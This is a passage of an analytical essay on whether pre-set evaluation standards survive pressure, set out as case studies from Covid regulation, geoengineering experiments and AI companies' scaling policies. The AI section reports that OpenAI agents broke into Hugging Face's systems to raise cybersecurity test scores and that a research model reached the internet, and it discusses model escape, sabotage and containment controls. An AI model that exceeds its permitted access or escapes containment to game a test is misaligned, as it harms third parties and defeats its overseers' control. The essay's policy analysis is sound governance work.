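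The wait would have done much more harm if nobody had started making doses. The government had paid companies to manufacture vaccines before the results came in, but left the decision on using them to the FDA. Officials in the 1976 swine flu campaign had committed to making and using the vaccine in a single decision.

The standard could not rule out rare harms. FDA staff told the advisers that longer-term safety would need further study even after a successful trial. Health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021 after six of its nearly 7 million recipients developed a rare clotting disorder.

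FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) records that the agency reissued its guidance in February 2021 and again in May, so the policy outlasted the administration that had fought it. But the standard never faced its hardest test, because both vaccines cleared the efficacy bar by more than 40 percentage points. If the best one had been 45 per cent effective, the FDA would have had to refuse it in the deadliest weeks of the pandemic, and many reasonable people would have wanted the agency to give way. The case is good evidence that a standard can survive while people wait for results, but much weaker evidence that one can survive a narrow failure.

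### Convalescent plasma

Six weeks before it published the follow-up rule, the FDA had relaxed its standards for convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease. By August 2020 doctors had given it to more than 70,000 Americans with Covid-19 through a programme with no untreated control group. The best evidence came from comparing patients who happened to receive plasma with many antibodies with those who received plasma with few. In one analysis, 8.9 per cent of the first group died within a week, against 13.7 per cent of the second.

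Senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought there was too little evidence to authorise convalescent plasma for COVID-19. Trump accused people at the FDA of delaying treatments until after the election. On 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention opened, the FDA authorised plasma for hospital patients.

Hahn announced the decision alongside the president and said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. In the data, the difference was about 5 in 100 patients. Hahn had mistaken a 35 per cent fall in the death rate for a fall of 35 percentage points, and he admitted the error the next day.

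The RECOVERY trial later randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24 per cent died in each group. In February 2021 the FDA narrowed the authorisation to plasma with high levels of antibodies, given early in the illness. Some trials have found a benefit from such early treatment, but by then doctors had given plasma to many patients it was unlikely to help.

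The FDA did not break the law, because a determined official could conclude from the available evidence that plasma met the looser emergency standard. The FDA had published no numerical threshold for plasma, so nobody could show that plasma had missed one. Plasma also had no manufacturer with a reputation to protect.

### Sputnik V

Russia's health ministry registered the Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 volunteers, none of whom received a placebo. A government decree from that April allowed the ministry to register products for use in emergencies on less evidence than usual if further studies followed. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia asked the ministry to wait for the large trial. But the government wanted to be first, and President Vladimir Putin announced the registration.

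The organisers of the large trial reported in February 2021 that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people had caught Covid-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo, an efficacy of about 92 per cent. Some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data, but the vaccine very probably worked.

Sputnik V's later success doesn't show that registering it early was a good decision, because nobody could have known in August 2020 whether it would prove effective. CureVac, a German company, also had a vaccine that produced antibodies in early trials, but it turned out to be 48 per cent effective in a large trial in 2021, just below the FDA's minimum. CureVac withdrew its application to European regulators, which did little harm because better vaccines were available by then.

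### SPICE and SCoPEx

Outdoor experiments in solar radiation modification (SRM) have also had to meet standards set beforehand, but most of the pressure on them came from people who wanted to stop the work.

SPICE, the British balloon project, planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to a height of one kilometre and spray it into the air. In 2011 its funders put a stage gate in front of the test. An independent panel had to judge whether:

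- the team had identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level;
- the test complied with the relevant regulations;
- the team had explained the project's nature and purpose clearly;
- it had described the possible future uses and effects of the technology, and planned to review them;
- it had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the first two points and wanted more work on the other three. Campaigners, led by ETC Group, demanded that the funders cancel the test, and in September the main funder postponed it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the test. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people involved in the project had filed on the delivery system before the project began.

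The stage gate delayed a test that was physically almost harmless, because the panel took public consent as seriously as safety. But none of the gate's five criteria dealt directly with patents or conflicts of interest, issues that helped end the test.

In 2019 Harvard appointed an advisory committee to review the science, safety and public engagement of its SCoPEx project. The team eventually hoped to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it wanted to begin with a flight over northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and Swedish environmental groups joined the protest. The committee recommended postponing even this flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The team agreed, and the Swedish company that would have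 launched the balloon withdrew. Harvard later ended the project without any flights.

The committee could only give advice, and Harvard had chosen its members, yet it ruled against the Harvard team on a test with almost no physical risk. However, following its advice did fairly little harm. The researchers lost years of work, but nobody outside the project was waiting for the result to save them from a disaster.

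### LOHAFEX

The LOHAFEX ocean fertilisation experiment went ahead despite an international decision against such work. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron to seawater to feed algae, which absorb carbon dioxide and may carry some of the carbon down when they die and sink. In Bonn in May 2008, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent this unless there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters. That October, the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, treaties on dumping waste at sea, adopted a looser rule that allowed "legitimate scientific research" after a case-by-case assessment.

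In January 2009 a German research ship left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean with 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, which German and Indian scientists planned to spread over about 300 square kilometres. Campaigners and Germany's environment ministry argued that this broke the Bonn decision, because the site was in the open ocean. Germany's research ministry suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea, obtained further scientific and legal reviews, and let it proceed about two weeks later.

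Supporters could say that the experiment met the London rule, and opponents that it broke the Bonn rule. A ministry that funded the institute running the experiment decided the dispute. The reviewers expected little environmental damage, so a neutral judge might have reached the same decision, but opponents had no reason to trust the process.

The experiment also produced useful evidence against ocean fertilisation. Small crustaceans ate much of the algae, and little extra carbon sank. Under a stricter reading of the Bonn decision, governments would not have had this result. The parties to the London treaties restated their precautionary approach to marine geoengineering in 2025, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)* (2025).

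### Make Sunsets

Make Sunsets, the start-up that sells cooling credits, faced no evaluation standard. In Mexico in 2022, one of its founders launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide without asking the government. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. US federal law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it, but does not require them to pass a scientific test. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the launches, and the company continued its launches.

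The scale required has limited the company more than the law has. Rivero reports in *Private companies have raised millions to block the sun* that changing global temperatures would take thousands of flights a year and at least the quiet tolerance of governments. The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Rivero that no venture capitalist could do this. Governments can therefore probably still stop a private deployment, but the company's balloons give little reason to expect that researchers and companies will follow voluntary rules.

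None of these four climate projects faced the demand that a real crisis creates. No government was asking for SPICE's water spray or LOHAFEX's iron to avert a famine, and no minister would have lost votes for delaying them. The cases show how funders, scientists and campaigners behave when a standard delays research, but they offer little evidence about whether a standard would remain in force during a climate emergency.

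### A simulated negotiation in London

Researchers have tried to supply the missing pressure through role-play. Danielle Young, who has argued that security motives could lead a state to use SRM, led an ARIA-funded project described in the University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*. One September, the project brought a few dozen scientists, international relations experts, military officers and former officials to Queen Mary University of London to negotiate over SRM. TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* and CHIP's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), which drew on a Wired report, describe what happened.

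The players represented governments, campaign groups, Indigenous peoples and technology companies on an emergency United Nations committee. The committee met three times: in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028. No player knew all the facts. From the start, the American and Chinese players refused to sign anything that limited research in their "national interest" or let the other side get ahead.

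The organisers then gave the Russian players an invented intelligence report linking an aircraft near the Bering Strait to a supposed American programme. The American players called it disinformation and began to suspect China, whose players had proposed a technology exchange to the player representing SpaceX. More accusations followed, and countries walked out. Young later revealed that China had not been running any experiments in the game.

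The later rounds went no better, and the last ended without an agreement. News of climate disasters barely changed the players' positions, and a fictional campaign group funded by fossil fuel money obstructed cooperation while claiming to support independent research.

The players' reaction to the disasters is the most interesting result, because whether people expect a climate emergency to force countries into cooperation or rash deployment, they assume that disasters change minds. But the disasters were fictional events on a briefing sheet, and the players had no frightened voters to answer to. They also had no agreed evaluation standard to keep or waive, so the game tested whether rivals could write rules together, not whether they would keep to existing ones.

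The design also made failure more likely. In BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), the organisers write that they did not want to push players towards an ideal solution and were looking for possible points of failure. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) argues that researchers should start from rivalry between states. This approach is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often negotiations would fail. The game was also the first in a series, apparently the ARIA-funded one in which all three games ended without agreement, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

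The results of other games also depend heavily on the storyline. In a Geneva simulation described by GESDA (2024), a scandal over secret experiments turned the public against scientists and led to calls for a moratorium. *100 experts wargamed the collapse of a vital Atlantic current* (Niranjan, 2026) describes exercises that found Europe and the United States badly prepared for such a collapse. Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse Warn* reports that governments in that storyline quickly set up task forces after a private briefing. The designers had decided in advance that a warning would move governments. To learn whether disasters matter, researchers would need to run the same game many times and include the disaster news in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

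### What the standards that held had in common

| Case | Standard set in advance | Who decided | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Covid vaccines | Published numbers for efficacy and follow-up | FDA, after a public vote by outside advisers | To act sooner | Held |
| Convalescent plasma | "May be effective", with no number | FDA | To act sooner | Authorised on weak evidence |
| Sputnik V | Large trial, waived by decree | Russian health ministry | To act sooner | Registered before the trial |
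| SPICE | Five criteria without numbers | Funder, advised by a panel | To stop | Postponed, then cancelled |
| SCoPEx | Committee review | Harvard, advised by a committee | To stop | Postponed, then cancelled |
| LOHAFEX | Two conflicting international rules | German research ministry | To stop | Went ahead |
| Make Sunsets | None | Nobody | To stop | Still launching |

Plasma and vaccines make the most useful comparison because the agency, its commissioner, the president and the year were all the same. The FDA kept its standard for vaccines but not for plasma, and its formal independence can't explain the difference because it applied in both cases. For vaccines, the FDA also had published numerical criteria, outside advisers who met in public, and companies that would not apply early. Publishing the criteria made any retreat from them visible, so the advisers and companies knew exactly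 what they were defending.

The two decisions differed in other ways too. People are rightly more cautious about injecting millions of healthy people than about treating a patient in hospital. The FDA had just been embarrassed over plasma, which may have made its officials more determined. Because there is only one clear success, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

SPICE and SCoPEx show that a standard without numerical thresholds can hold when the pressure is to stop, because an unsure panel can recommend delay. But under pressure to act, vague wording favours those who want to go ahead.

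Finding allies for a strict SRM standard would be harder than it was for vaccines. Pfizer would have survived the failure of its Covid vaccine, but a start-up whose only product is reflective particles might not survive a failed evaluation, so it has less reason to defend a demanding test. More likely allies are countries that fear losing their rainfall, and insurers or aircraft makers that might have to pay for the damage. They would also have to defend the standard for much longer. Under the vaccine standard, Americans had to wait a few weeks for results that were already on their way, but Reflective estimates that a well-informed decision on SRM is at least ten years away.

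## Whether AI companies' safety standards have held

Unlike the makers of Covid-19 vaccines, an AI developer usually designs its own safety tests and judges the results itself, so its safety standard depends heavily on whether it will keep a rule that costs it money. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study because it began in September 2023 with an explicit promise to stop training stronger models if the company's protections fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, having never had to stop training because of it.

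### The promise to pause

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into *AI safety levels* (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Its own models were then at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

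Each level called for stronger protection against theft and misuse. Staff would test for the next level every three months, and also whenever a model's *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. They aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which they expected real danger. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test would therefore have at most about two-thirds of that dangerous amount by the next.

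If a warning was triggered before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the danger was real. If it was, training could not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already surpassed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

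Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were, since that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

The policy had an exception under which Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

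This resembles the plea of necessity in international law, since both require a grave and imminent danger. But Anthropic did not have to show that nothing safer would work, and it only had to consult governments, which had no power to refuse. The rogue state was only an example, so Anthropic could have argued that some other situation qualified.

### A wider exception

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and widened the exception. The new clause, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would add little risk by doing so. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard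 to persuade the US government to regulate.

The trigger had changed from an imminent global catastrophe to a careless competitor, and the new clause no longer required consulting governments beforehand. It also relied on *marginal risk*, the risk one actor adds to the risk others already impose, although the 2023 footnote had rejected that reasoning.

Relying on marginal risk can be misleading when several companies do it at once. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own 2 points small beside the 8 points from the other four, even though together they create a 10 per cent risk.

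Anthropic loosened its testing rules at the same time. Staff no longer had to fix tests in advance or keep the sixfold margin, and they could wait six months between full assessments instead of three. In return, they had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, which was stricter than waiting for a warning sign.

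Two changes in 2025 made Anthropic's policy easier to comply with. In March, the company dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below. On 14 May, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing one.

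### The safeguards of May 2025

Later that month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It followed a cautious rule and applied them because its staff could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The staff had not shown that the models would help, either.

The new protections included *classifiers*, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Making them work involved many departments, including the engineers who ran the service and the staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic would not have achieved this much protection without something very like the policy. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies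 in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, so he has inside knowledge but also an obvious conflict of interest.

This was a success for the standard, because Anthropic accepted costs even though the evidence was uncertain. But Anthropic never had to stop training or selling its models, and it later described the costs to the company as reasonable. The episode shows that Anthropic would keep a promise whose costs it considered reasonable, which is less than it had promised in 2023.

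### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for more capable models became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it couldn't meet them alone (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it.

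Karnofsky argues that one company's pause would do little good because some rivals are close behind and would see it as an opportunity. They might also find it easier to raise money and recruit staff, while the company that paused would look alarmist. He adds that a company is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down if it is in the lead.

This argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can go to a rival. It's weaker when the danger comes from inside the company. If a model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, not building it removes that particular danger, whatever rivals do. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could specify them correctly in advance.

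Karnofsky also thinks the thresholds were much less clear than he and others had expected. He had imagined companies crossing a recognisable line, early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince governments. Instead there was a wide "grey zone" in which a company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. More than nine months after activating the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk those safeguards were meant to reduce was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Anthropic adds that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

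A company that paused in the grey zone would be asking rivals and governments to follow it on evidence it found inconclusive itself. Karnofsky expects this would look like crying wolf. For the same reason, he doubts that invoking the old escape clause would have caused much public alarm. He thinks other developers would instead have concluded that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

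Karnofsky's most original argument is that the policy put pressure on the people doing the evaluation. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required security against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping or severely restricting development, perhaps for years. Anyone who reported that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done enormous damage to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he expected the problem to get worse.

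Karnofsky's argument matters for designing evaluation standards because a heavier penalty makes a rule look stronger but also gives the company more reason to skew the measurement. Anthropic relieved that pressure by reducing the penalty. Drug regulation instead keeps the penalty and gives the decision to someone outside the company. The argument therefore supports outside evaluation at least as well as it supports dropping the pause.

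Karnofsky prefers targets that are "ambitious but achievable", reasoning that a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. Anthropic now publishes such targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an internal system that finds *jailbreaks*, tricks that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's approach, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and finishing early may mean the goal was not ambitious enough.

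### The charge of a broken promise

Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. One critic, quoted in the comments under Karnofsky's post, had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to shirk responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and always included a warning that Anthropic might relax it if other developers did not make similar commitments. He dislikes the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to the policy, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

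The concession matters because the 2023 text was explicit. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in bold type. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. GovAI credits such frameworks with serving as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. So the policy probably had real influence, some of it while people believed the policy was stricter than it turned out to be.

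Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and explained the change openly, so the charge of deception is hard to sustain. But anyone who relied on the promise to pause lost it, including employees who joined because of it and legislators who thought companies had the problem under control. They lost it at a time when Anthropic's leaders thought the thresholds might be less than two years away. Karnofsky defends the timing by saying that a change at the last possible moment would have looked much worse. That is true, but changing the policy earlier also meant that the promise ended before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it.

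The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at the Seoul summit to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. That promise included no exception for cases where rivals were breaking the same promise.

### What the policy now requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies mainly on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover the models it has released and some that only its staff use.

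Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer normally approve each report and decide whether to proceed. The procedure is stricter if the company believes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry and relies heavily on marginal risk to justify proceeding. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in governing the company, must both explicitly approve the report.

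The exception requires two approvals and a public explanation, so it is harder to use quietly than the 2024 footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards without a special vote. But neither approving body judges the evidence as an outsider would, and a company's directors owe duties to the company.

Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They can publish their criticisms but can't stop a release.

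Anthropic has kept some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
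| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and careless. This is the most likely form of an AI emergency, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it, though it would "strongly consider" pausing. Even the promises in the table apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, which companies usually keep secret. Karnofsky himself describes these commitments as more a signal of intentions than a solution, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both small.

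### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its own frontier safety framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that it might relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
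- publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements;
- assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level than its rival's.

As written, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's from 2024. OpenAI has to wait until a rival releases a system before lowering its safeguards, whereas Anthropic could lower its own when a rival was on track to cross a threshold. The last condition also limits how far competition can weaken safeguards, because two companies can't keep lowering theirs in response to each other if each must stay more protective than the other. It could still allow very weak safeguards if the rival has almost none.

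| Exception | What must happen first | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival crosses or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
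| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Meet the four conditions above |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk | Publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and trust |

In each case the company decides whether the conditions apply. OpenAI has since revised its rules, as Axios reported in August 2026 that it would. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

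### The automated-research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic soon reached the kind of threshold that Karnofsky had worried about. This threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the current policy, Anthropic crosses it if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, probably because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

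Anthropic has rewritten this definition repeatedly. In July 2026 it specified that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Even with exceptional access, the evaluators could not tell from the scores alone whether the rate had doubled, because the interval includes values both below and above two.

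In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On 9 November, in a document about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an official filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the claim in the filing on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the research.

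Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause, and the filing fits his prediction. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for clearer proof. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and a misleading prospectus can bring legal penalties, so securities law may explain its candour just as well as the new policy does.

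Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required security strong enough to stop state-level thieves. Unless Anthropic had used its escape clause, it would probably have faced the long pause that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Under the current policy, the finding led to more outside scrutiny but no automatic halt.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down voluntarily that month. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that it had delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build more capable ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to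 January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

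Sceptics doubt that the delay means much. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, so the finding of 10 November can't have prompted the decision. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

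TechTrenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by inventing one in a prospectus. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so they may be able to check such claims in future. The more basic weakness is that Anthropic could end a voluntary delay at any time without breaking a rule.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its work, for more visible reasons. In the summer of 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*,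 the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

OpenAI began a wider pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains these models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

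These pauses show that a leading developer can stop, but they are little evidence of whether one would stop for a year. An 11-day pause gives rivals little chance to catch up, and OpenAI could expect to finish the repairs quickly. In September it also knew what had gone wrong, because the model had reached the internet, so nobody had to decide whether an ambiguous test result amounted to danger.

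In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Nothing has proved him wrong since, because OpenAI's September pause followed an accident and Anthropic's delay was voluntary. Stopping after an accident is valuable, but it doesn't protect against a first accident that nobody can reverse.

### Measurement, willingness and rivals

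The right fix depends on whether Anthropic's promise to pause failed because nobody could measure the danger, because the company was unwilling to accept what it would lose by pausing, or because other companies made no matching promise.

Measurement was clearly a problem, but from October 2024, Anthropic's policy required staff who were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold to act as though it had. They did this in May 2025, so ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the pause. It mainly weakened Anthropic's plan to use the thresholds to convince everyone else, and increased the pressure on its evaluators by leaving more to their judgement.

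Better tests would help with that, and so would giving the decision to someone with no stake in it. METR's review is a start, but METR could only publish its disagreement about the July models, months after Anthropic had trained them. Anthropic could also redact non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

Anthropic's willingness to follow its safety standard is harder to judge because it never had to do so when compliance was very difficult. It complied when the required safeguards were manageable and changed the rule when it expected the next ones to be ruinous. Those events are consistent with either sensible planning or a failure of will. In either case, a company that can rewrite its own standard will have the strongest reason to do so just before the standard matters most.

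Anthropic blames the lack of matching action by others, and this explanation has considerable merit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, but this gave no assurance that either would stop when Anthropic did. Although sixteen companies had made the Seoul promise, companies had no reliable way to check each other's unreleased models, and no one could penalise a company that broke the promise.

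By autumn 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it. If rivals were the main obstacle to Anthropic promising a pause again, a slowdown that outsiders could verify should make it willing to do so. If it still refused, its refusal would be better explained by what Anthropic would lose by pausing.

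### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer may also face pressure from a government that wants to use its system without restrictions. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and Anthropic would not drop its limits. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a firm's products out of defence work.

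In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

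The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government could press a developer in a real emergency, when officials might want safeguards removed within hours and could describe any refusal as a threat to national security. The disputed limits are about how a customer uses a model, so they are separate from the capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's objection was not that the Pentagon had skipped an evaluation.

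Anthropic kept its limits despite considerable losses, so a company can sometimes hold out against a powerful customer. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more in the long run. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Yet a developer needs that ability to block misuse, correct a fault or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If governments buy only systems that the developer can no longer influence, they will lose that protection where a failure could do the most harm.

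## Ways of binding a decision in advance

A company or government that writes its own evaluation standard can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Economists, lawyers and political theorists have studied stronger forms of pre-commitment for decades, mostly for central banks and constitutions.

### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and not to untie him, even if he asks. In 1979 the social theorist Jon Elster used the story to analyse how people protect themselves from their own later choices.

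Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* lists the main techniques: removing an option, making it more costly, delaying it, and keeping oneself from learning about it. A treaty could ban solar radiation modification (SRM), a liability law could make it more costly, and a waiting period could delay it. A research ban would keep governments from learning how to do it.

The story of Ulysses and the Sirens makes self-binding look wise because readers already know that the Sirens are deadly. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) describes asking students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. In a real crisis, that question is hard to answer because the official who wrote the rule years ago was calmer, but the official facing the crisis knows more about it.

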